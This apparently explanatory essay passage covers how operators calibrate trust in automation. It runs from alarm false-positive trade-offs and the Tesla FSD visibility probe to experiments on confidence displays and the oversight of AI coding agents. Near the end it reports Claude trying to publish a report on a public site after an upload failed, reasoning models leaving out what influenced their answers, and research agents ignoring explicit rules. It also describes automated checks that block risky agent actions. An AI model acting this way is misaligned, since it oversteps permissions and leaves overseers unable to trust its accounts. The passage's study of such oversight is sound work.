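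In the example, a sensible operator would trust the alarm's silence much more than its sound. A sounding alarm is wrong 98 per cent of the time, but when the alarm is silent, the chance of a fault is only about 1 in 9,500. The operator's responses to the two can still affect each other, since someone who has heard fifty false alarms may begin to doubt its silence too.

Operators usually discover a false alarm within minutes, when they check and find nothing wrong. They may not discover a miss until the fault does damage, and until then they rely on the alarm as much as before.

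This gives designers an incentive to reduce false alarms even if the system then misses more faults. Suppose they raise the threshold so that the alarm sounds in only 0.5 per cent of normal checks but detects only 60 per cent of faults. About 11 per cent of alarms are now real, six times the earlier share. Operators will probably find the alarm much improved, although it misses four times as many faults as before. Ford made a similar trade-off when it stopped its cruise control from slowing at high speeds for stationary vehicles.

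Whether fewer false alarms are worth more missed faults depends on how much harm each kind of error does. An alarm that sounds less often may be better if a missed fault does little harm or a second safeguard will catch it. If a miss could kill someone, the designer needs a good reason to accept more misses, and the operator needs to know that the alarm will miss more faults.

### Tesla's warnings about poor visibility

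An American investigation of Tesla concerns whether Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, fails to detect its own limits. FSD is partial driving automation that relies only on cameras to monitor the road. Tesla began to phase out radar in mid-2021 and added a "degradation detection system", software meant to detect when conditions such as glare, fog or dust impair the cameras and to warn the driver.

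The US road safety regulator, NHTSA, opened an inquiry into Tesla's FSD in reduced visibility in October 2024, after four reported crashes. By March 2026 it had identified nine, one of them fatal, according to its *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026). In the crashes it reviewed, FSD failed to detect common conditions that impaired its view, or gave no alert until immediately before the impact. Tesla's answers revealed more crashes, and in each, FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

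Tesla started work on an update in June 2024, seven months after the fatal crash and one day after submitting its report on it. By Tesla's own analysis, the update might have made a difference in three of the nine crashes. NHTSA was concerned that the updated system also failed to warn drivers properly. On 18 March 2026, it upgraded the inquiry to an engineering analysis covering about 3.2 million vehicles and added six more incidents. NHTSA has to take this step before it can pursue a recall, according to Just Auto's *NHTSA steps up Tesla FSD probe*.

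NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), sent to Tesla in July, suggests that the drivers may not have known that conditions had exceeded the system's abilities, or that they were responsible for intervening. It also mentions that in 2024 Tesla changed the colour of its "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed the chime. If an alert often appears without good reason, making it silent makes it less annoying, but a driver who is looking at the road can easily miss it. In the take-over experiments, drivers responded faster to requests they could hear or feel than to ones they could only see.

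The letter asks Tesla to explain that decision and to say whether its efforts to reduce false detections led to more missed ones. It also lists public statements about the system, including Elon Musk's claim that FSD "can operate in all conditions". A driver who believed that would have less reason to take a yellow message seriously.

Tesla had until 12 August 2026 to reply. Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026), an overview written after another Tesla crash in October, lists no development in the case after the March upgrade. As of early December, no recall, case closure or published reply from Tesla was known.

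The investigation is still open, and the regulator has not concluded that the system is defective. The regulator selected these crashes because they happened in poor visibility, so they cannot show how often the warnings work. The total may also be too low, since Tesla told investigators that gaps in its data kept it from consistently identifying all such crashes. The drivers could presumably see glare or fog for themselves, but not how well the cameras were working in it. A driver whose car had handled fog before might reasonably take the absence of a warning as a sign that they were working well.

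### What feedback costs

Feedback takes time and attention, and operators may have little of either. With the alarm that is right once in 56 times, an operator who takes ten seconds per check spends more than nine minutes on checks for each real fault. That would be acceptable in a power station if the fault could destroy the plant, but not in a car, because a driver cannot look away from the road for ten seconds even once.

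A useful display can become a hazard if it distracts the driver, as the navigation screen did in the San Antonio crash. A detailed picture of the car's plans could help the driver understand the machine but make a stopped vehicle harder to notice. Feedback through the steering wheel or seat avoids this problem, though it can convey much less.

Habituation, a weakening response to a signal that recurs without consequence, is harder to design around. An operator may reasonably decide to ignore an alarm that is nearly always false, but a habituated operator barely notices the alarm and so makes no decision. Making the alarm louder may restore the response for a while, but if it is still usually false, the extra noise also gives people a stronger reason to disconnect it.

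Norman wrote that attempts to keep people informed often either left out too much or turned the machine into a nagging "back-seat driver". He wanted feedback that was continual but unobtrusive, like conversation in a good crew, and admitted that nobody yet knew how to produce it. One of his own cases shows why this is difficult, because the slowly turning control wheel gave continual, unobtrusive feedback and the pilots still missed it.

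Designers can match the strength of a signal to what the operator has to do about it. An autopilot could continuously show how much of its available correction it is using, give one notice when the figure reaches a quarter, and sound an alarm only when the crew must prepare to take over. The designer still has to choose those thresholds in advance, and each one involves the same trade-off between false alarms and misses. A first officer can decide each time whether to speak up, with some idea of how busy the captain is.

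## Experiments on whether feedback improves trust calibration

Norman had no experiment showing that better feedback would make automation safer. Researchers have since tested many kinds of feedback on pilots, drivers, students and online volunteers, with conflicting results. The results differ partly because some studies measure stated trust, others appropriate reliance, and others joint performance. Joint performance is how well the person and the machine do together, for example in avoiding crashes or answering questions correctly.

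Wischnewski and colleagues describe an experiment in which Khastgir and colleagues taught people what an automated vehicle could and could not do. This raised people's trust in both a capable vehicle and a less capable one. The higher trust in the less capable vehicle seems to suggest overtrust, but people also had fewer accidents with it, perhaps because they knew when to watch it.

### Seeing errors and learning the reasons for them

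Seeing a machine's mistakes can make people trust it too little. In *The role of trust in automation reliance*, Dzindolet, Peterson and colleagues (2003) ran three studies in which students looked at slides of terrain and said whether each one showed a camouflaged soldier. An automated aid also gave an answer. The students trusted the aid at first, but after seeing it make errors they distrusted even reliable aids.

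Learning why the aid might err prevented this loss of trust. Students who knew the reason trusted and relied on the aid more. This helped them when the aid was good, but it also led them to trust and rely on a poor aid more than it deserved.

Suppose the reason given for the aid's mistakes was that it mistook shadows for soldiers. A student could use that to pick out the slides that needed a second look, which would improve the resolution of their trust. Or the student could treat it as an excuse for the aid's mistakes on every slide. An overall rise in reliance looks more like the second response.

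Explaining the machine's reasoning may help even less. The U.S. Army's *When it comes to robots, reliability may matter more than reasoning* describes a study in which people watched teams of soldiers and robots. The robots always explained their actions, and in some trials they also gave their reasoning. People's trust depended on how reliable a robot was, whatever it explained. After a robot made one error, people continued to rate it as less reliable even when it made no more, and their ratings recovered only slowly. The study measured the opinions of observers, and people may behave differently when they have to decide whether to use a robot.

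Telling people afterwards how well they or the machine did has also had mixed effects on trust calibration. Wischnewski and colleagues cite one study in which neither kind of feedback changed calibration and three in which feedback improved it.

People can also lose trust in a machine by correcting it. In the first of three experiments in *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust, but Task Subjectivity Matters* (Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan, 2026), participants checked an AI system that found objects in photographs. Some only marked its answers right or wrong, while others also moved the boxes it had drawn. Those who moved the boxes trusted the system less and thought it less accurate. Whether they believed the system was learning from their corrections made no significant difference. All the groups thought the system got worse over time, although its accuracy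 never changed.

The other two experiments used a system that identified the topic of a text, and participants adjusted its list of the most relevant words. Giving this feedback did not reduce their trust, and they thought the system was improving, although again it stayed the same. Honeycutt and colleagues attribute the difference to the task. Moving a box fixes a mistake, because the box is either around the object or not, whereas the choice of words is partly a matter of opinion. In both cases people's impressions of the system changed when the system had not, so a designer cannot assume that working closely with a system will teach users how accurate it is.

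### Live confidence and visible limits

Some of the best evidence for feedback comes from pilots. McGuirl and Sarter (2006), in *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, had 30 instructor pilots each fly 28 approaches in a moving simulator, with an aid that helped them detect and handle ice on the aircraft. Half knew only the aid's overall reliability. The other half also saw a continually updated display of its confidence level.

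The pilots with live confidence information had significantly fewer stalls caused by ice. They were also more likely to reverse their first response when it wasn't working, and they estimated the aid's accuracy more precisely. Few other experiments have shown feedback improving beliefs, decisions and safety together.

An overall reliability figure could not have done this, because it is the same on every approach. But the confidence information has to reflect how likely the aid is to be right. The pilots believed that the aid was a neural network, but according to Wischnewski and colleagues this was a cover story. A real network's confidence might match its accuracy less closely than it would in an aid built for an experiment.

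In *Making adaptive cruise control (ACC) limits visible*, Seppelt and Lee (2006) tested a display that showed a machine's limits instead of its confidence. Adaptive cruise control keeps a set distance from the vehicle ahead. In their simulator, it could use only a third of the car's braking power, so it could not keep that distance if the vehicle ahead braked hard. In heavy rain, its radar sometimes lost the vehicle, and the car sped up.

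The display used a single yellow shape to show time headway, time to collision and the difference in speed between the driver's car and the vehicle ahead. Time headway is the distance to the vehicle ahead divided by the driver's own speed, and time to collision is the same distance divided by the difference in speed. A car travelling at 25 m/s, 37.5 m behind a vehicle travelling at 20 m/s, has a headway of 1.5 seconds and would hit it in 7.5 seconds if neither changed speed. The shape moved down the screen as the headway shrank, grew taller as the time to collision fell, and grew wider as the difference in speed increased. A car closing on the vehicle ahead therefore produced a growing triangle, like a give-way sign. Dashed lines marked the limits of the system's braking.

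Each of the 24 drivers, some with the display and some without, made two 20-minute drives with cruise control available. One drive had spells of heavy traffic and the other had spells of rain. In traffic, drivers with the display braked sooner and more often when the system reached its limit. They had no collisions, while the drivers without it had five. Five collisions is a small number, and the statistical test treated them as independent. If one or two poor drivers caused most of them, the evidence for the display is weaker than it appears.

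Seppelt and Lee also examined the 163 times drivers switched the cruise control off, by button or by braking. They classed an intervention as safe if the driver acted in good time. With the display, 38 of 87 interventions were safe, compared with 27 of 76 without it. That difference could easily be due to chance. The clearest benefit was in one group of early interventions, mostly in traffic. Drivers with the display made nine of these, and drivers without it made two.

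In the rain, the display made no significant difference to how drivers responded to failures. Its colour faded from yellow to grey as the rain got heavier, and its shape froze when the radar lost the vehicle ahead. Seppelt and Lee thought the fading had hidden the freezing, which was the sign drivers needed to notice. Drivers could also see the rain, and many had already switched the system off. Failures happened only while the system was on, so there were few for the display to help with.

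Watching the display did not seem to overload anyone. Throughout the drives, people listened to descriptions of restaurants and answered questions about them. In the rain, people with the display answered in 2.9 seconds on average, compared with 4.1 seconds for those without it, and were no less accurate. However, reading a message would compete with looking at the display in a way that listening to questions does not.

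Experiments with more automated cars disagree about whether showing drivers the car's uncertainty interferes with their other tasks. In 2013 Helldin and colleagues put people in a simulated self-driving car that was less capable in snow and on difficult roads. Some of them saw seven bars on the dashboard that showed how certain it was that the car could cope. They took over faster than the others when they had to, and they also spent longer on other tasks. *Automation Transparency*, a later simulator study, found that drivers adjusted their behaviour to several levels of uncertainty and took over more safely, but that the visual display increased their workload and interfered with their other tasks. If the display is meant to let people safely look away from the road, needing to look at it partly defeats its purpose.

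### Cues that appear only when trust seems wrong

With a continuous display, people have to notice for themselves when they are relying on the machine too much or too little. A system could instead monitor what they do and interrupt only when their reliance looks mistaken. It would need to estimate how likely the machine is to succeed at the task and how likely the person is to succeed without it. Handing over a task the person would do better suggests overtrust, and keeping one the machine would do better suggests undertrust.

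Okamura and Yamada (2020), in *Calibrating Trust in Autonomous Systems in a Dynamic Environment*, had 70 people inspect roads for potholes using a simulated drone. At each of 24 checkpoints, participants either accepted the drone's automatic inspection or examined the picture themselves. The drone was right 88 per cent of the time in good weather and 50 per cent in a storm. A separate group of 32 people, who inspected every picture themselves, were right 83 per cent of the time in good weather and 79 per cent in a storm. The best strategy was therefore to use the drone in good weather and inspect by eye in a storm.

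Everyone could see an indicator of the drone's current reliability. Some participants also got a cue when they repeatedly made the worse choice: "This choice might not be a good idea." The weather changed after every eight checkpoints. The table shows how often people chose to inspect by eye.

| Weather, in order | Feedback | First eight | Second eight | Third eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good, storm, good | Indicator only | 23% | 28% | 26% |
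| Good, storm, good | Indicator and cue | 19% | 50% | 22% |
| Storm, good, storm | Indicator only | 46% | 32% | 63% |
| Storm, good, storm | Indicator and cue | 45% | 22% | 71% |

In the first pair of groups, people with only the indicator hardly reacted when the storm came, although the screen went dark and the indicator dropped. Those with the cue switched to inspecting by eye about half the time, which was better but still far from ideal. Using the success rates above, inspecting 28 per cent of storm pictures by eye would give about 58 per cent correct answers, compared with about 65 per cent for inspecting half and 79 per cent for inspecting all of them.

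The cue had a weaker effect in the second pair of groups. By the last storm, people without the cue had also learned to distrust the drone, and the gap between 63 and 71 per cent could easily be due to chance. Joint performance followed the same pattern. Okamura and Yamada measured it by how well people and drone together distinguished pictures with potholes from those without, on a scale where 0 means guessing. In the first pair's storm, the group with the cue scored 1.29 and the group without it 1.02, while in the second pair's last storm the scores were 0.73 and 0.67.

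A cue of this kind had no benefit in a later experiment at the University of Western Australia. In *Calibrating Reliance on Automated Advice* (2025), participants managed missions for uncrewed vehicles by agreeing or disagreeing with automated advice. When their trust was inappropriate, some received a message telling them to take their time and check the display carefully. These participants used the advice no more accurately than those who never got the message.

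The same experiment varied how much the display revealed about the automation. With the more transparent display, participants used the advice more accurately, decided faster, found the work less demanding and trusted the system more. The message did not add to these benefits. This null result does not prove that the message had no effect, but the same people did improve on the same task when the display was more transparent, so a task that was too easy or a lack of effort is unlikely to explain it.

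The wording of the two cues probably explains much of the disagreement. Okamura and Yamada's cue appeared only when the other option was better, so it effectively gave people the right answer. People who saw the Australian message were told to be careful but had to find out for themselves what was wrong. Such a reminder can help only people who have stopped checking and would recognise the error if they looked.

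A system can give people the right answer only if it can determine what that answer is. Okamura and Yamada could determine it because they controlled the weather in their experiment and had measured how well people inspected the pictures. A car could give the cue only if it could predict that its driver would handle the next bend better than it could, and that prediction would also be a strong reason to hand over control.

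In *CRiDiT*, Ding, Herbaut and Salinesi (2026) built a chatbot for hiring, financial and legal questions that estimates the user's trust and its own trustworthiness while it runs, each on a scale from 0 to 1. It estimates trust mainly from whether the user accepts its answers and partly from ratings. If trust is 0.8 and trustworthiness is 0.5, the gap of 0.3 suggests overtrust. If the gap exceeds a set threshold, the system warns the user and prompts the language model to respond differently.

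In 15 sessions with 144 recorded steps, the chatbot tracked changes in both numbers, but Ding and colleagues found serious weaknesses. The estimate of trustworthiness started from a general benchmark score, which may not reflect the task. It then depended on an observer, who entered evidence by hand and judged how serious each problem was. The system used stricter thresholds in riskier situations, but they did not make it respond according to risk. The design also called for explanations when users overtrusted the chatbot, even though corrections narrowed the gap in all six cases where they occurred.

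Six cases without a comparison group show very little. A correction can also narrow the gap by improving the answer without changing the user's trust, which may be more useful. Wischnewski and colleagues describe a robot, built by Chen and colleagues, that estimated how much its partner trusted it and adapted its actions, which improved how the pair worked together. Adjusting the machine to a person's trust is often easier than changing that trust.

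### Confidence scores and stated limitations

Machine-learning systems can attach a confidence score to each answer, so showing live confidence takes little extra work. In an early, much-cited test, Yunfeng Zhang, Vera Liao and Rachel Bellamy (2020) had people predict incomes with help from an AI system. Wischnewski and colleagues report that showing the system's confidence helped people calibrate their trust, but explaining individual predictions, such as by showing which facts about a person had counted most, did not.

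Later results are more mixed. The survey by Wischnewski and colleagues includes one study in which displaying the probabilities behind a system's answers did not help people judge its trustworthiness, and another in which unreliable uncertainty cues led to overtrust. Results on explanations also vary. Visual explanations helped in one experiment, but in another, explanations helped only when the system was unreliable. Elsewhere, more information about a system made people worse at catching its mistakes, possibly because there was too much to take in.

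People can also give more weight to what they see a system do than to what they read about it. When Rechkemmer and colleagues gave participants false figures for a system's reliability, the participants soon disregarded the figures and relied on the results they saw. This is reassuring only where people can see the results. These experiments also used numerical scores, so they do not settle how people respond when a language model writes that it is "fairly sure".

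*Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* tested whether telling people about an AI system's weaknesses before they start helps. The 418 participants, a broad sample of British adults, each assessed 15 predictions about whether a skin mark was melanoma, a dangerous cancer. For every case, they saw the AI's melanoma score, a score for how familiar the case was to the system, and a map of the parts of the picture that most influenced the system.

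Before starting, one group saw no example predictions. Three others saw confident examples, unconfident ones or one of each. The last group saw one of each and also learned that rotating, blurring or brightening a picture slightly could greatly change the AI's answer. A check by the researchers indicated that this group had registered the warning. But the warning made no lasting difference to answers on a standard trust questionnaire once the researchers allowed for how trusting people had been beforehand. Ratings of individual cases differed somewhat between this group and the group with no examples, though not consistently across measures. Trust did not differ reliably between the warned group and those who had seen examples without the warning, so even the effect on individual cases may be partly due to the extra information in general.

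People's trust also did not become better calibrated over the 15 cases, but this is less discouraging given that participants never learned which predictions were right. Someone without medical training who sees a melanoma score of 98 but no diagnosis has little basis for learning when to trust the predictions.

The study concludes that the cases people encountered mattered more than what they had been told. Participants saw one of five sets of cases, and the set accounted for about 31 per cent of the variation in how well their case ratings matched the AI's performance. What they had read beforehand added about 3 per cent. But some of the 31 per cent may be an artefact. Suppose everyone gave a rating of 70 regardless of what they saw, and the AI was right 70 per cent of the time in one set and 50 per cent in another. The first group would look perfectly calibrated and the second poorly calibrated,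 even though neither had responded to the AI's performance. Consistent with this, the set of cases explained only about 6 per cent of the variation in the ratings themselves.

All of these measure stated trust. Participants never had to decide whether to see a doctor, so the study does not show whether the warning would have changed what they did.

### Why the results disagree

A signal improves reliance only if it separates the cases where the machine is right from those where it is wrong. Even then, joint performance improves only if the person can do better than the machine in the cases the signal flags. Suppose a machine is right in 80 of 100 cases and marks 40 of the 100 as doubtful. The person accepts its other 60 answers and decides the doubtful cases alone.

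| Signal and person | Machine right in the 60 other cases | Person right in the 40 doubtful cases | Total right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good signal, person right 70% of the time | 57 | 28 | 85 |
| Useless signal, person right 70% of the time | 48 | 28 | 76 |
| Good signal, person right 50% of the time | 57 | 20 | 77 |

With the useless signal, the machine is right in 80 per cent of both marked and unmarked cases, and the person makes the results worse by stepping in. The signal in the last row is as good as in the first, and the person's trust rises and falls when it should, but the cases that are hard for the machine are also hard for the person. This feedback would appear to succeed if a study measured stated trust, but to fail if it measured joint performance.

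This explains several of the results. In Seppelt and Lee's traffic drives, the triangle crossed a line when the cruise control reached its limit, and the driver could look up, see the other vehicle and brake. In the rain, the fading colour showed that conditions were generally bad, which drivers already knew, but gave little indication of whether the radar was failing at that moment. McGuirl and Sarter's participants were instructors who could tell from the aircraft whether their response to the ice was working. People judging skin cancer had only a short introduction to the warning signs to check the AI's answer against.

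Timing matters too, but it explains less. Live information has generally worked better than a fixed figure given at the start, and people may find it hard to apply an early warning about blurred pictures to the twelfth case. Okamura and Yamada's cue came after people had made at least two poor choices. That was soon enough for spotting potholes, with more than 20 seconds on average for each checkpoint, but a driver may not survive the second mistake. But the Australian message failed even though it appeared while people were still working, so good timing cannot make up for too little information in the signal.

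These experiments don't show whether the benefits would last. Okamura and Yamada's participants finished in about nine minutes. Seppelt and Lee's cruise control could fail up to 44 times in a 20-minute drive, and they acknowledged that this might have made drivers unusually alert to failures. They argued that their experiment might therefore underestimate the display's value, since drivers who rarely see a failure rely on the system more and need more help. But those drivers also have less reason to look at the display. If its triangle has signalled nothing important for a year, they may overlook it, as the Royal Majesty's crew overlooked the letters on their receiver.

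Researchers pack failures into short sessions because waiting for them to happen in normal use could take too long. Suppose drivers miss 40 per cent of a car's failures without a display and 20 per cent with one. To have a good chance of detecting even this large improvement, a study would need about 80 failures in each group. If the car fails once in 1,000 trips, that means 80,000 trips per group, or more than a year of driving for 100 people who each make two trips a day. A manufacturer with cameras in hundreds of thousands of cars could record that many trips in a day.

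## Designing AI systems that people can supervise

Companies that run AI agents already hold records on that scale. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed millions of interactions between people and agents, many of them in Claude Code, an agent that writes software and runs commands on its user's computer. Such records show how operators behave in their own work, which the experiments on displays and cues could not show.

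An AI adviser, such as a chatbot that suggests a diagnosis, changes nothing until someone acts on its answer. An agent takes actions itself, so its user has the job Sheridan and Hennessy described. Findings about attention from cockpits and control rooms should apply to this job with little change, because they concern people. Findings about time apply less well because, unlike an aircraft, an agent can usually stop halfway through a task without harm, and its user can often restore an earlier version of a file. Only 0.8 per cent of the nearly one million agent actions that Anthropic sampled appeared irreversible, although an AI model made that judgement from limited information. But an agent can also delete a database before anyone has time to read the command.

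### Uneven ability

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often the company's agents completed researchers' tasks without help. The estimates were 79 per cent for monitoring training runs (the long computations in which a model learns), 35 per cent for launching them, and 25 per cent for writing the code that serves a finished model to its users. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the rate was 46 per cent. A researcher who knew only that last figure would trust the agents too little with monitoring runs and too much with writing serving code.

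An average like this can rise even if the agents do not improve. If half of a team's tasks are monitoring and half are serving code, agents with these success rates complete 52 per cent of them. If monitoring rises to 80 per cent of the tasks, they complete 68 per cent. OpenAI's overall figure for two-to-four-hour tasks was only 23 per cent in March, and the company cautioned that part of the increase may come from changes in what researchers delegate, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación sin ayuda humana* (2026). If so, the increase is partly due to researchers learning what the agents are good at.

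People also contribute to many of the successes. OpenAI's first *Research acceleration* report (September 2026) found that someone intervened at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. Failures can be hard to spot, because work an agent appears to have finished may contain mistakes that need substantial correction, as TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* points out.

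A model's ability can be uneven even within one kind of task. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The five best models answered 96 to 98 per cent correctly on a single try. When they had to get every repeat and close variant of a question right, they averaged 85.8 per cent. Nearly three-quarters of all wrong answers involved seeing something in an image. Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model had already answered wrongly, so failures should be rarer in everyday use.

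When a model is inconsistent, operators learn less from watching it succeed. We can safely assume that a colleague who solves an easy problem today will solve it tomorrow, but a model that solves a problem once may fail at it the next time. Small inconsistencies also add up over a long task. An agent that gets each step right 97 per cent of the time, with independent errors and no chance to correct them, completes a 20-step task without a mistake only 54 per cent of the time (0.97²⁰). Real agents do better when they detect and correct their own errors, but the operator then needs to know how often they do so.

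*Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (Morris, Altman and colleagues, 2026) proposes measuring each model's profile of strengths and weaknesses. This would be more useful to operators than an overall score if they acted on it, but there is some reason to doubt that they do. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents and found that the autonomy they reported giving the agents varied much more between developers than between activities. Some of the differences between developers may be justified, since they work on different software with different agents. But if agents' success varies between activities as widely as OpenAI's figures suggest, one would expect developers to vary their trust between activities too.

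### How sure a model sounds

People usually judge a chatbot's confidence from its wording. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) compared that impression with the model's internal confidence. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next piece of text, so for a multiple-choice question, researchers can read off the probability it gave each option. For questions with short written answers, Steyvers and colleagues asked the model whether its own answer was true and recorded the probability it gave to "true".

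The researchers then showed 301 people the questions with the model's answers and explanations, but not its probabilities, and asked how likely each answer was to be right. People overestimated the model's accuracy. Their trust also had poorer resolution than the model's own probabilities, because they were worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. Longer explanations made people more confident even when the answers were no more accurate.

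In a second experiment, Steyvers and colleagues had the models write explanations that opened by expressing low, medium or high confidence. When the researchers selected the explanations whose wording matched the model's internal probability, both gaps narrowed. This resembles McGuirl and Sarter's result with pilots, except that the explanations conveyed confidence in ordinary words.

The size of the overestimate may not apply elsewhere. Steyvers and colleagues chose questions across the whole range of model confidence, so the models were right only 50 to 63 per cent of the time. People used to easier questions would have expected better. Most participants also lacked the expertise to check the answers, and the models are now several generations old. The effect of length is harder to attribute to these factors, because it appeared when the questions and models were the same.

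Careful wording helps only if the confidence behind it indicates whether the AI is likely to be right. In the quiz tournament described in *AI, Take the Wheel*, AI teammates gave a confidence score with each answer. An operator would most want to consult such a score when disagreeing with an AI, but when teams and AIs disagreed in the tournament, using the AI's score to choose between their answers was little better than tossing a coin. One question asked for the element midway between boron and fluorine in the periodic table. One AI answered carbon with 93 per cent confidence, and another correctly answered nitrogen with 87 per cent. The question writers tried to make questions hard for both people and machines, which probably made the scores look worse than they would in routine work.

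### Whether an agent can be Norman's talkative colleague

Norman wanted automation that would mention a growing problem as a first officer would, and agents can now do this. Claude Code often stops on its own. Anthropic found that on the most complex tasks it asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than users interrupted it. In 35 per cent of its stops it offered a choice between approaches, and in 13 per cent it asked about a vague or incomplete request. An autopilot that asked questions like these would have greatly helped the crew with the leaking fuel tank. Anthropic adds that Claude may not be stopping at the right moments. Checking this would require comparing its questions with the errors it went on to make.

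An agent's account of its work may also leave out what mattered. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) added hints to multiple-choice questions and examined the cases where a hint changed the model's answer. The hint appeared in Claude 3.7 Sonnet's written reasoning in only about a quarter of those cases, and in DeepSeek R1's in 39 per cent. Newer models may omit less, but an operator reading a fluent explanation cannot tell which reasons are missing.

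An accurate account of a system's faults is of little use unless someone acts on it. In AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, researchers gave agents the main questions of two unpublished papers, thousands of dollars' worth of computing and six days. The original authors rejected both papers the agents produced. The agents' own automated reviews had already found many of the faults that the experts later raised, but the agents added caveats and carried on in the same direction. They also ignored explicit rules about how to divide their time and finished with more than half their budget for AI use unspent. This is thin evidence about agents in general, because there were only two cases and the reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers. Still, an operator who had read the automated reviews as they appeared could have stepped in days earlier.

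Norman's first officer also had the advantage of seeing the instruments himself. An agent that has misread a file will repeat the misreading in its account, much as the Royal Majesty's hourly plots repeated the GPS receiver's error. Designers can help people catch such errors by showing the account next to records the agent does not write, such as a log of the commands it ran, a list of changed files, and the results of tests it cannot edit. Passing tests do not prove that code is correct, but Wu and colleagues cite interviews in which developers sometimes treated them as proof and found agents' code hard to review.

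*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), an interview study of software practitioners, found that seeing an agent's reasoning helps only users who can keep up with it and make sense of it. One interviewee felt that following an agent too closely made them "more of a maintainer of AI" than someone who benefits from it. It is best to use an agent's account to decide where to look, and to rely on other evidence for the checking.

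### Approving each step

A designer can put an agent's operator in the loop for every action, in the loop only for the plan, or on the loop with a way to interrupt. The same model can work under any of these arrangements, and *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) argues that developers should therefore choose an agent's autonomy deliberately, whatever its capabilities.

People can stop paying attention when they have to approve each step, even though this looks like the safest design. Until August 2026, Claude Code asked by default before running a command or changing a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls the resulting loss of attention, which Mitchell and colleagues warned about, "approval fatigue". One interviewee in *Let the Agent Do It?* stopped worrying once the requests became familiar, and another approved them without much thought when rushing to deliver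 something.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97 per cent of these requests. That figure alone is weak evidence, because nearly all the requests are probably harmless and a careful user would approve those too. Better evidence comes from an experiment Anthropic commissioned with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through a coding session, the researchers replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. They gave the same commands to auto mode, an automatic check that blocks actions it judges risky. The table shows the full results, reconstructed from the totals Anthropic published.

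| | Tester blocked it | Tester approved it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic check blocked it | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Automatic check allowed it | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

The testers caught 13.6 per cent of the dangerous commands, and the automatic check caught 89 per cent. The testers' rate fell from about 17 per cent early in a session to about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests, a decline consistent with Bainbridge's account of monitoring. The bottom row matters most for a designer who hopes to use both. The testers caught six of the 116 commands that the check missed, so adding a person to the check would have raised the total caught from 937 to 943.

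Anthropic sells the product that did well in this experiment, and the testers were working on someone else's project with nothing of their own to lose. Anthropic also did not report how many harmless commands the check would have blocked in the experiment, and a check that blocked everything would have scored 100 per cent. In real sessions that its safety systems had flagged, serious harm that the user had not asked for appeared in 6.3 per cent of those with manual approval and 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode, but users chose their own mode and may have chosen it to suit the task. Even with these limitations, manual approval is clearly an inadequate safeguard if it misses six out of seven dangerous commands.

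A rough calculation shows why people stop reading requests. Suppose a developer gets 200 requests a day, spends five seconds on each, and one in 10,000 is dangerous. A dangerous request would arrive about once every 50 working days. If the developer noticed 13.6 per cent of these, they would catch one about every 368 working days, after roughly 100 hours of reading. If an automatic filter passed on only the riskiest 1 per cent of requests, and these included all the dangerous ones, the developer would see two a day and one in 100 would be dangerous. People would probably read those more carefully, but catching dangerous requests would then also depend on the filter.

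Being careful in one part of the job does not make people careful in another. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 61 per cent of the developers who carefully reviewed most or all of an agent's code still often approved at least one type of action without a close look. Reviewing the code cannot make up for this, because an action such as reading a password file may leave no trace in the code. Awareness of the danger was not enough to make people check either. Developers who knew of security or privacy incidents approved actions without close review more often than others did, perhaps because heavy users both hear of more incidents and approve more requests.

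### Approving plans and interrupting

Claude Code users reject 39 per cent of the plans it presents, compared with 3 per cent of its requests to act. A plan comes before any work is done, it concerns what the user wants, and the user has only one to read. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) likewise found that developers begin overseeing an agent while they configure it and plan the work. This fits Norman's proposal that drivers keep making the high-level decisions. Rejected plans are not necessarily dangerous, as many users may have preferred another approach.

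Plans also leave out what the agent will do when something goes wrong. Anthropic describes a case from its own offices in which Claude was supposed to upload a report to an internal drive, a step nobody reading the plan would have objected to. When the upload failed, Claude tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site instead. The automatic check blocked that attempt and prompted the user to decide what to do next.

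People can also let the agent work and interrupt it when necessary, and experienced users do this more often. People with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions let it run without any manual approval in about 20 per cent of sessions, and by 750 sessions the share exceeds 40 per cent. Interruptions also rise, from 5 per cent of turns (spells of work by the agent) among new users to around 9 per cent among experienced ones. Anthropic sees this as a shift from approving every action to active monitoring.

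That may be right, but interruptions would probably rise even if experienced users were paying less attention. A user who approves each step can correct the agent by refusing a step, and has little need to interrupt. Many interruptions also have nothing to do with danger. In about 32 per cent, people supplied missing technical context or corrected something, and in 17 per cent the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. To find out whether operators monitor well, researchers would have to count the errors operators could have stopped and how many they did stop.

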